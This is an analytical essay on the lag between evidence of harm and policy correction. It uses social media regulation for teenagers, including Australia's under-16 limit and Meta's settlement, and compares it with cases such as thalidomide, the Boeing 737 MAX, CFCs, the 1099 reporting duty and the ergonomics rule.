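In November 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues reported, using surveys of about half a million American teenagers, that the share with many symptoms of depression had risen by about a third between 2010 and 2015, as smartphones spread. Teenagers who spent more time on social media and electronic devices tended to have more symptoms. But unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use their phones more, and other things changed after 2010.

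Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski answered in January 2019 with an analysis of three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions and control variables they choose, so Orben and Przybylski ran a great many of these analyses and looked at the whole range of results. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others objected that this figure averaged social media with television and games. They found considerably stronger links for girls when they looked at social media alone.

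Following the same children for several years can show whether social media use precedes symptoms or follows them. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children, starting at age nine or ten. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, but symptoms did not predict later use. A University of Manchester team followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and reported in early 2026 that heavier use did not predict more anxiety or depression the following year.

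Experiments are better evidence of cause, but most of the participants have been adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied about 35,000 American users of Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election, paying some to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for one. Six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ), and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times from 2004, and found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. These students were older than the children age limits cover, and early Facebook was a much simpler product.

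Newer work has not settled the matter. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15. Those who had used social media, or had started younger, had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But each factor explained only about 1 to 5 per cent of the variation in symptoms, and children who start early may differ in other ways. In *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, a literature review for clinicians, Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) rejected a simple model based on screen time. They thought the risk depended more on the adolescent's vulnerability and on harmful content, including content that algorithms amplify.

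Small average effects can matter when nearly every child is exposed. Suppose that 10 per cent of teenagers have symptoms severe enough to need treatment, that symptoms follow a normal distribution, and that social media shifts everyone by 0.06 standard deviations. The share needing treatment would rise to about 11.1 per cent, or 110,000 more in a population of ten million teenagers. If the effect falls mostly on a vulnerable minority, the harm to them is much larger than the average.

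Such effects are also hard to detect. A trial needs about 4,400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 63 for an effect of 0.5. Allcott's experiment could be so large partly because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cooperated.

### What the companies knew

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had copied before leaving. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure referred to girls who already had such issues and was based on their own reports, which are weak evidence of cause. Facebook replied that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

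Another internal study was more informative, but the public learned of it only in November 2025, from filings in a lawsuit by American school districts. In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and has since said that the method was flawed. The objection is reasonable, because people who expect to feel better without Facebook may well report that they do. But outside researchers could have judged it themselves if Meta had published the results.

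A regulator may wait years for information it requests. In early 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asked the platform X for details of its safety work. X argued that it did not have to disclose them. According to JURIST's *Australia federal court orders X to pay $465,000 fine* (2026), a court rejected that argument and fined the company, three years after the request. Lindblom's point about rights in information applies more strongly here than it did to tobacco. An outside scientist could buy a cigarette and test it, but the feed that a platform shows to a 13-year-old exists only on that child's phone and the company's servers.

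### American law since 1996

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It was part of a law meant to keep indecent material away from children. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the law's main restrictions on indecency because they violated free speech, but left Section 230 in place.

In 1998 Congress required websites to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Ed Markey, who sponsored the measure in the House, has said he wanted a higher age and accepted 13 as the best he could get. Platforms then made 13 their minimum age. A site for the general public has to comply only if it actually knows that a user is under 13, so a company that checked ages carefully would have taken on duties it could avoid by not checking.

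Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, five months after the first articles based on Haugen's documents. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it, and it lapsed at the end of the year. House leaders and civil liberties groups feared that it would restrict speech. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. *Social media, adolescent mental health, and diet*, an analysis of policy documents, lists national or multinational digital safety laws focused on protecting children from harmful content only in Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore.

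State legislatures acted sooner, but federal judges suspended many of their laws. In April 2023 the governor of Arkansas signed a law requiring parental consent for minors' accounts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued, and a judge blocked the law on 31 August, the day before it was due to take effect. Judges also blocked laws in Ohio, Utah and California. The rulings were more mixed in 2025. In August the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-verification law while the case continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14.

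The companies thus escaped the Arkansas law less than five months after it was signed. As with the bans on leaded gasoline, business got quick relief from a burden, but the burden was not necessarily a mistake. The judge considered whether the law violated the Constitution, which is a different question from whether it would have protected children.

### The verdicts and the settlement

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman by designing their services to be addictive. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that a verdict in New Mexico had come the day before. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn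 the verdict in June. Both companies appealed in July.

The plaintiff's lawyers attacked the design of the platforms rather than the posts on them, to avoid the 1996 immunity. If appeals courts accept this, plaintiffs will be able to sue many other websites on the same basis, including small forums that can't afford a trial. Concerns like this made some of Meta's critics uneasy. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns against celebrating. A verdict also provides little evidence about the average teenager, because jurors decide whether a company harmed one person.

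The states' case was much bigger. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, after an investigation prompted by newspaper reports in 2021, and nine attorneys general filed separate suits. The federal trial opened in Oakland in August 2026 and ended about a week later, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), or up to $16.8 billion according to court records (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). The larger figure equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

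The agreement's conditions may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to cap children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, stop sending them push notifications during school hours, limit displays of "like" counts, and check ages more reliably. Judges had blocked several state laws with similar aims, but Meta gave up its objection to these terms by agreeing to them. However, the agreement binds only Meta, so a teenager who reaches the daily cap on Instagram can still open TikTok.

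### Australia's age limit

Australia's parliament passed the Social Media Minimum Age Act on 29 November 2024, eight days after the government introduced it. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still watch some content without an account.

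The first official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), compares a survey of more than 4,000 parents and children just before the law took effect with a follow-up of about 1,000 of them three months later. The share of children aged 10 to 15 who had an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. Half of those who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent, which suggests that some children had begun to hide their use.

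Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, found even less change. They surveyed 408 adolescents before the law and three months after, and compared those just under 16 with those just over. The law covers only the younger group, and the two should otherwise be nearly alike, so a jump in use at 16 would be the law's effect. They found no clear jump, and more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms.

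Barnes and colleagues' sample was small, though. They had planned it to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a difference of ten points. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16, which may be a sign of some effect. Their method also can't detect a change in what is normal among friends, because 15- and 16-year-olds share classrooms. The official survey did find signs of such a change. The share of children who agreed that most children their age used social media fell from 85.1 per cent before the law to 74.0 per cent three months later.

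None of this shows whether a well-enforced age limit would help. In an editorial summarised by BMJ Group, Amrit Kaur Purba warns against confusing how well a policy works with how well it is implemented. Platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first three months, according to Social Media Today, but one child can have several accounts, some of them no longer in use.

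In March 2026 the regulator announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The communications minister, Anika Wells, accused the platforms of doing "the absolute bare minimum because they want these laws to fail" (quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal). Meta responds that it has removed more than 750,000 accounts, and argues that phone operating systems or app stores should check ages once for every app. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October the government expected to sue over all five services but had not yet done so. The eSafety Commissioner's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* explains the delay: "we do not have a fine-issuing button", so her office must prove systematic failures in court.

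The law may not survive a High Court challenge by Reddit and a rights group called the Digital Freedom Project, which have argued that it violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026) reports the government's answer that the law is necessary to protect developing brains. The court heard the case on 3 and 4 November 2026, according to the High Court of Australia's *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia*.

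Other governments did not wait for these results. Barnes and colleagues report that by June 2026 the British government had announced a similar limit with further restrictions, and the French National Assembly had passed one for children under 15. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are also advancing such laws, and JURIST mentions Malaysia and Indonesia. If age limits turn out to be useless, several countries will have made the same mistake at nearly the same time, and they will have learned less from one another than if they had adopted the limits one after another.

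### How long the correction has taken

The table starts the clock either with Twenge's study, as the first credible evidence, or with the disclosures of 2021.

| Starting point | Years until Australia's age limit, December 2025 | Years until Meta's settlement, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twenge's study, November 2017 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Published internal research, September 2021 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

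Nobody has yet shown that the age limit or the settlement protects children, so these are minimum lags.

Governments have taken about nine years if we count from 2017, when the first strong warning appeared, and children who were seven then have since passed through the ages at risk. But Orben and Przybylski published their much more reassuring analysis 14 months after that warning, and a government that waited a few years for better studies acted sensibly. If we count from 2021, the response looks reasonably quick, because four or five years is an ordinary time for a large law. However, the 2021 documents added little evidence that social media causes harm. They revealed that the company had studied the problem privately, which changed the politics more than the science, so counting from 2021 mostly measures how fast governments respond to a scandal.

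A starting date of 2017 fits the definition of the correction lag better, and by that count the correction has still moved faster for social media than for cigarettes, where it took 13.5 years from the first major American study just to reach the Surgeon General's report. The American lag for social media could still become long if Congress leaves the matter to settlements and the appeals courts reject the design argument. Anyone who thinks that no study has yet demonstrated serious harm would say that the lag has not begun.

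### Other explanations for the delay

Free-speech law explains much of the difference between the United States and other countries since 2023. American judges blocked state laws on free-speech grounds. Australia's constitution does not explicitly protect freedom of speech, as Shepparton News points out, and the country adopted its age limit in eight days. But free-speech law doesn't explain why no other country adopted such a limit earlier. The US Constitution also doesn't prevent Congress from repealing Section 230, which is an ordinary statute, or from raising the age in its privacy law. The companies used the free-speech argument, but so did groups with no financial stake, many of which would have opposed the state laws even if no company had profited.

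Users' own demand is a more serious rival explanation, because legislators might reasonably hesitate to take away something so popular. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites an Australian government study in which 96 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. In Bilston's survey, three-quarters of the young users intended to continue after the ban.

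But people may use a platform mainly because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in 2023 with American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, give it up. Young children may choose differently from these adult students, but Australian parents describe similar pressure. Before the law, 22.6 per cent of them felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed, and three months later 17.3 per cent did. About two in three supported the age restrictions at both times. A platform's popularity is therefore a weak reason to oppose a limit that applies to everyone, and more a reason not to leave each family to set its own limit.

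The scientific uncertainty was real, and the companies did not create most of it. Researchers with no industry money disagree about the same surveys, and the effects they are looking for are small. Tobacco companies, by contrast, ran a campaign to manufacture doubt. The social media platforms did keep their own data private, which probably prolonged the disagreement, though nobody can say by how much.

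Australia acted while the evidence was still unclear, which suggests that uncertainty was not the main obstacle to regulation. In 2026, Barnes and colleagues still described the evidence as largely correlational and the links as often weak. Politicians seem to have responded to parents, the disclosures and one another. Uncertainty may have helped the companies resist regulation before 2021, but it did not prevent regulation afterwards.

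### Who broke the delay

The correction began when an employee and a newspaper made public what Meta had kept to itself. US state governments then achieved more by suing than by passing laws. A state has to defend its age laws against NetChoice, but an attorney general who sues Meta can demand its documents and question its executives under oath. California was among the states that sued in 2023, even though Meta has its headquarters there, which on Lindblom's account of the privileged position of business gave the state more reason than most to defer.

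Foreign governments went further on age limits, and they had fewer jobs at risk because the largest platforms are American or Chinese. They still faced lobbying. According to Shepparton News, Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that American technology firms had lobbied strongly against the country's social media ban and that some had engaged in "pretty grubby behaviour" aimed at her personally. The companies also disagreed among themselves. The Australian prime minister has said that Apple's chief executive supported the ban, and Meta's proposal to check ages in app stores would move the work, and presumably some of the blame, to Apple and Google.

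Because the platforms still carry out the age checks, they influence how well the law works and whether other governments think it worth copying. Australia has responded by raising the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that the commissioner can now demand companies' internal documents and summon current and former employees for questioning.

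## Repealed rules and withdrawn products as comparison cases

Leaded gasoline and cigarettes are famous largely because governments took so long to deal with them, and social media is in the news because governments are still arguing about it. Anyone looking for such cases would find plenty whether or not correction is asymmetric. Suppose governments made 100 errors that profited firms and 100 that burdened them, and 20 of each kind lasted more than twenty years. Profit would then make no difference, but a historian who wrote only about the 20 lasting errors that profited firms could easily give the impression that it did. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome. Testing for asymmetry also requires knowing how many errors that profited firms were corrected quickly and how many that burdened firms were left in place.

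By Little's law, slow cases are also overrepresented among the errors in force at any moment. If half of all errors last 2 years and half last 20, the average is 11 years. But the 20-year errors make up ten-elevenths of those in force on a given day, so the errors in force that day last about 18 years on average.

The table adds cases of the three missing kinds. A repair counts as fast if it came within five years of the first credible evidence or complaint.

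| | Fast repair | Slow repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burdening error | US 1099 reporting duty; luxury tax on yachts; ergonomics rule (probably not an error); Canada's digital services tax (unknown) | Airline and trucking regulation (which also sheltered some firms); nuclear licensing (disputed) |
| Profitable error | Thalidomide; Boeing 737 MAX; CFCs in American spray cans | Leaded gasoline; cigarettes; CFCs in other uses; light regulation of social media (disputed) |

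These cases are also hand-picked, so the number in each cell doesn't indicate how common that kind of case is. But they can show whether profit always delays correction, and what the fast corrections had in common.

### Burdens lifted within three years

| Rule | Adopted | First warning or complaint | Withdrawn | Who gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1099 reporting duty | March 2010 | July 2010 | April 2011 | About 40 million businesses and other payers |
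| Federal ergonomics rule | November 2000 | Before adoption | March 2001 | Employers |
| Luxury tax on yachts | November 1990 | By June 1991 | August 1993 | Boat builders and buyers |
| Canada's digital services tax | June 2024 | Before adoption | June 2025 | Large technology companies, mostly American |

The reporting duty was part of President Obama's health care law. American businesses already had to file a Form 1099 with the Internal Revenue Service when they paid someone $600 or more in a year for services. The law extended this duty to payments for goods and payments to corporations, starting in 2012 (Pettit and Liu, 2011, *CRS Examines Reporting Provisions in 2010 Healthcare, Small Business Laws*). A self-employed person who spent $600 at an office supply store would have had to send the store a form. The duty had a reasonable purpose, because people are less likely to declare income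 that nobody else has reported, as Congress's auditors testified in GAO's *Small Businesses* (2010). The official estimate was that it would raise $17.1 billion over ten years, according to *Lawmakers seek repeal of new 1099 forms* on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

In July 2010 the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, warned that the burden might be disproportionate to the benefit. The IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate Submits Mid-Year Report to Congress* (2010) says that the duty would have covered about 40 million businesses, charities and public bodies, and that the Advocate had not yet reached a conclusion about its merits. Without waiting for that conclusion, the House voted for repeal by 314 to 112 and the Senate by 87 to 12, according to the National Cotton Council's *President Signs H.R. 4 into Law* (2011). The Journal of Accountancy reports that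 Obama signed the bill on 14 April 2011, more than eight months before the duty would have begun.

The duty was probably a mistake. The expected revenue comes to about $43 a year for each of the 40 million payers, and an hour or two of bookkeeping could easily cost more than that. The bookkeeping would also have used up people's time, whereas the extra tax would only have moved money between groups. But this calculation is rough, and nobody had yet filed a form under the new rule. Congress also had to replace the lost revenue, and KFF Health News' *Obama Makes It Official* (2011) reports that it did so by reclaiming money from people whose incomes turned out higher than they had estimated. The law's title shows that this money was help with health insurance, so households paid for the relief to business.

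The ergonomics rule is a worse example of correction. It would have required employers to reduce injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted it on 14 November 2000, ten years after the Secretary of Labor announced that there was enough evidence to consider a rule. EHS Today's *Business Hails Congressional Vote on Ergonomics* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce lobbied heavily for repeal. Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Goes Along With Senate Vote On Ergonomics Rules* (2001) reports that the Senate voted to overturn the rule with 56 votes in favour, and the House followed the next day by 223 to 206. President Bush said in his *Statement on Signing Legislation To Repeal Federal Ergonomics Regulations* (2001) that the rule would have cost employers billions of dollars in exchange for uncertain benefits. He signed the repeal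 on 20 March 2001, 126 days after OSHA adopted the rule.

The evidence at the time didn't show that the rule was mistaken. A National Academy of Sciences panel had just concluded that workplace changes can reduce these injuries, according to *Ergonomics plan can reduce injuries, says panel*. Opponents replied that this was not an endorsement of a federal rule, as *Study raises questions about ergonomics rule* (2001) reports. They had a point, since an intervention can work in some factories without being worth its cost everywhere.

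Washington State adopted its own ergonomics rule in May 2000, and its labour department estimated that the benefits would be about four times the costs. *Ergonomics and Regulatory Politics* (Silverstein, 2007) recounts that a court upheld the rule in 2002 but that voters repealed it in November 2003 by 53.5 to 46.5 per cent. ISHN's *Voters reject Washington state ergo rules* reports that a builders' association had raised $1.4 million for the repeal campaign. The state never enforced the rule, but some employers seem to have acted in anticipation. *Company Representatives' Experiences of Occupational Health Surveillance* (Eliasson, Dahlgren and colleagues, 2021) summarises an evaluation which found that hazardous exposures, injuries and absence fell, and that exposures rose again after the repeal. If that is right, the rule was sound and repealing it was a mistake that was profitable for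 businesses.

Silverstein argues that the rule did best where officials and judges had to give reasons based on the evidence, and worst in the legislature and at the ballot box. He was not a neutral observer, having been a senior official in the department that wrote the rule, but the sequence of events fits his account. Both repeals also made it harder to try again, which matters because making policy in small steps is safe only if later steps can reverse earlier ones. The voters' initiative barred the state from writing a similar rule unless federal law required one. The Congressional Review Act, which Congress used for the first time against the OSHA rule, bars an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form without new legislation.

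Boat builders had a stronger case against the luxury tax. From January 1991, buyers paid 10 per cent on the part of a boat's price above $100,000. The industry claimed that the tax had destroyed 19,000 jobs within six months, on top of the 80,000 to 90,000 lost to the recession, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Luxury Tax May Scuttle Boat Makers* (1991). Dennis Zimmerman, an economist at the Library of Congress, told senators that the tax was probably not to blame for the fall in sales. Congress's auditors couldn't separate the effect of the tax from that of the recession, according to GAO's *Luxury Excise Tax Issues and Estimated Effects* (1992).

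The industry itself said that a 1 per cent rise in price reduced sales by 2 per cent. The tax added $6,500 to the price of a $165,000 boat, or about 4 per cent, so it should have reduced sales of such boats by about 8 per cent. But sales of boats above the threshold had fallen by half, from about 9,000 to 4,500. By this rough calculation, the tax would explain about a sixth of the fall. Even for the most expensive boats, where the tax approached 10 per cent of the price, it would explain less than half. Still, officials expected the boat tax to raise only $3 million in its first year, so even small job losses would have been enough to make it a bad tax.

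The same law taxed expensive cars, but Congress kept that tax when it repealed the ones on boats, aircraft, jewellery and furs in August 1993. Talley and Zimmerman (1999) write in *Excise Taxation of Luxury Goods* that Congress accepted the argument about jobs but kept the car tax because it was the only one that raised much money, more than $2.7 billion by September 1997. Congress later set it to shrink each year and expire after 2002. Yacht builders were thus free of the tax in under three years, while car sellers had to wait twelve. A government has its own reason to keep a burden on business that brings in a lot of revenue.

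Canada's 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' digital revenues became law in June 2024. A year later President Trump broke off trade talks over it. On 29 June 2025, the day before payments fell due, Canada announced that it would rescind the tax. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) gives the trade negotiations as the reason and does not describe the tax as a mistake. Parliament completed the repeal in March 2026 with the *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), which backdates the repeal to June 2024. Canada then refunded the about C$647 million it had already collected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Set to Complete Refunds of Defunct Digital Services Tax* (2026).

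Lindblom's account of business privilege fits this case only indirectly. Companies such as Alphabet and Meta do not employ a large share of Canadians, so they could do little on their own to cause unemployment in Canada. But the United States could threaten Canadian exporters on their behalf. Britain and France kept their own digital taxes at the time, so US leverage did not work everywhere.

Only the yacht tax had been in operation long enough for anyone to learn much from it. The governments cancelled the other three rules before they had really been tested. Cancelling a rule this early may spare firms a needless cost, but officials never find out whether it would have worked.

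### Burdens that lasted

American regulation of airlines and trucking is the clearest case of a costly rule that lasted for decades. The government began licensing trucking firms in 1935. By 1959 economists at Harvard had published a detailed case for more competition in transport, but Congress did not pass the main trucking reform until July 1980, 21 years later. For airlines, the lawyer Michael Levine drew attention in 1965 to the low fares on California's unregulated routes. Congress deregulated the industry in October 1978, 13 years later.

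Later evidence strongly supports calling these rules a mistake. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1995 that airline deregulation saved passengers about $12.4 billion a year. By 1985 deregulation had cut rates for small truck shipments by about 17 per cent. Some people lost, including unionised truck drivers, whose wages fell.

But the rules burdened some firms and protected others. Shippers paid too much, and new carriers couldn't enter the market. Existing trucking firms could treat their licences as valuable assets, and after the reform accountants made them write off that value. The protection was worth less to the airlines. They spent much of the money from high fares on free drinks, roomy cabins and other ways of competing for passengers, according to an anniversary article in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation.

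By the definitions used here, trucking regulation was a burdening error for shippers and a profitable one for licensed truckers. Some of the shippers were very large companies, so the regulation's long life counts against a simple version of the claim, in which any large firm that loses money gets quick relief. It doesn't show that governments neglect burdens on business in general, because the truckers profited from the regulation. The Regulation article, like Peltzman, attributes the timing of reform more to high inflation than to research.

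Nuclear licensing is a better test, because it burdened the whole industry, including big companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse. Until 1989 a power company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, so it could spend billions of dollars on a plant and then wait years for permission to switch it on. President Carter proposed simplifying the process in 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a combined licence in 1989 and first issued one for a new plant in 2012. In 2025 President Trump was still trying to speed up the commission, ordering it to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

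One argument that strict nuclear licensing was a mistake is that nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity, even including the Chernobyl accident. If licensing delayed or prevented a reactor and a coal plant ran in its place, people breathed more smoke. Few of those who became ill would have connected their illness to a licensing decision, so most had no reason to complain about it.

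One serious objection is that nuclear power may have a good safety record partly because regulators were strict. Another is that licensing may not be the main reason Americans stopped building reactors. Orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that safety regulation explained only part of the rise in construction costs, and that labour supervision and other indirect costs contributed a great deal. The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia got their licences in 2012 but did not start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the original budget. Some licensing rules, including the old two-stage process, were probably mistaken, but it is much harder to say that the whole system was.

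Whichever view is right, the powerful nuclear industry complained for decades and got limited relief. Officials had reason to fear being blamed for an accident, many voters opposed nuclear power, and coal and gas companies gained when reactors were delayed. Restrictions on saccharin and food irradiation may be other examples of lasting burdens, though fewer large companies depended on those products.

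### Harmful products withdrawn quickly

Thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal introduced in 1957, caused severe malformations when women took it early in pregnancy. In mid-November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned the company that the drug was probably responsible. A newspaper published the story on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug from the West German market within about a day, less than two weeks after Lenz's warning. The drug stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962 and in Japan for longer. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide.

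Doctors had already told Grünenthal that some patients taking the drug were suffering nerve damage, and a Scottish doctor published a letter about this in December 1960. Measured from that letter, the correction took eleven months. Because of the nerve damage, Frances Kelsey, an American official, asked for more evidence before she would approve the drug, so it never went on general sale in the United States. Grünenthal played down the reports and kept selling the drug until doctors linked it to malformations in babies. The malformations were otherwise so rare that a doctor could notice a handful of cases, and only months passed between taking the drug and the birth.

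The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) erred in approving the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control system, which could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The FAA had relied heavily on Boeing employees to do the certification work, and the pilots' manual did not mention the system. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March.

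The correction lag for the Boeing 737 MAX was 135 days, counted from the first crash to the American grounding, although people often cite only the three days after the second crash. The FAA knew in November 2018 that the control system was dangerous. In December, it estimated internally that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the system. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. This looks like deference to a major exporter, although the FAA may also have sincerely overestimated what pilots could do in a few seconds. The correction was still very fast compared with those for lead and tobacco. The FAA allowed the redesigned aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

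Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States ended their use in most spray cans by the end of 1978, four and a half years after the warning. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in September 1987 and later strengthened it. Rich countries stopped nearly all production at the start of 1996.

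By the measure used for lead and cigarettes, the lag in correcting CFCs was four and a half years for American spray cans and more than 21 years for the remaining uses, the latter slightly longer than the strict estimate for leaded gasoline. CFCs have a reputation as a quick correction because of the treaty's success, and the treaty was signed only 28 months after the Antarctic report.

This difference is informative because the chemicals and the evidence were the same. Spray can makers could switch to pumps or to other propellants, some of them cheaper. The household products company S.C. Johnson dropped CFCs in 1975 and advertised the fact. Refrigerator makers had no equally convenient replacement. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for one around 1981, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986. In March 1988 it announced that it would phase out CFCs. By then it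 stood to earn money from the replacements, though stronger evidence against CFCs also appeared that month.

### What the fast repairs had in common

The next table compares the profitable errors on five conditions that might explain the speed of repair.

| Product | Visible, traceable victims | Ready substitute | Rival firms that gained | Liability at the time | Few producers | Time to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
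| Thalidomide | Yes | Other sedatives | Some | Uncertain | Yes | Two weeks to 11 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Other aircraft | Airbus | High | Yes | 4.5 months |
| CFCs in spray cans | No | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | 4.5 years |
| CFCs in other uses | No | Not at first | From the late 1980s | Low | Yes | 21.5 years |
| Lead in gasoline | No | Alcohol, but less profitable | Carmakers from 1970 | Low | Yes | 20 years or more |
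| Cigarettes | Many victims, but decades later | No | Few | Low until the 1990s | Yes | 54 years or more |

Mistakes were corrected fastest when the victims were visible and the harm could be traced to its source. In the two fastest cases, the harm was unusual and followed soon after exposure, and investigators could link individual victims to one product. Smokers with lung cancer were also visible, but they had smoked for decades, and nobody could prove that a particular cigarette, or even smoking, had caused a particular tumour. The history of lead shows the same contrast between the deaths in factories and the harm from exhaust.

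Spray cans show that a product can be withdrawn without visible victims. Nobody could point to a person whose skin cancer came from a can of deodorant. But people could give up CFC sprays with almost no sacrifice, and most of the companies that filled the cans could keep selling them with a different propellant. When a substitute exists, the dispute is about how to make the product rather than whether to have it. Whether a substitute is ready depends partly on the firms, as DuPont's interrupted research shows. In a more extreme example, Midgley denied that lead had any substitute, though his own laboratory had studied several.

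Rival firms help correct a policy mistake only when the correction happens to serve their own interests. Carmakers turned against leaded gasoline once they needed catalytic converters, and sellers of pump sprays gained from fear of CFCs. Airbus was Boeing's main rival, but regulators had their own reasons to ground the 737 MAX after two crashes in five months.

Liability is harder to separate from traceability, since victims seldom win damages unless they can show what injured them. Keeping an aircraft in service after two similar crashes could cost Boeing a great deal in damages. Tobacco companies won nearly every case for forty years by disputing the cause or blaming the smoker. Families harmed by thalidomide also waited years for compensation, so the prospect of a large judgment probably influenced the drug's withdrawal in 1961 less than the publicity did.

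Every case in the table has few producers, so that can't explain why some mistakes were corrected quickly. Having few producers may make a product easier to withdraw, because officials have only a few companies to deal with, but as Olson argued, a few companies can also organise resistance more easily. A rule can also be repealed quickly when it burdens many firms. The 1099 duty fell on tens of millions of payers, and Congress repealed it in about a year because trade associations already represented many of them and could describe the cost before payers incurred it.

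### How much is left for profit to explain

Burdening errors, like the factory's useless filter, usually meet the first condition automatically. Removing a burden also seldom requires a substitute, except when lost revenue must be replaced, which may be why the car tax lasted longer than the yacht tax. So governments might repair burdening errors sooner on average simply because they are easier to see and undo.

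If visibility were the whole explanation, profit would make little difference among equally visible errors. The fast cases fit this fairly well. Where the harm was obvious, the profitable error lasted about as long as one burdensome rule and less time than the other. The 737 MAX kept flying for 135 days after its first crash. The ergonomics rule lasted 126 days from adoption to repeal, and the 1099 duty lasted about nine months from the first official warning to repeal.

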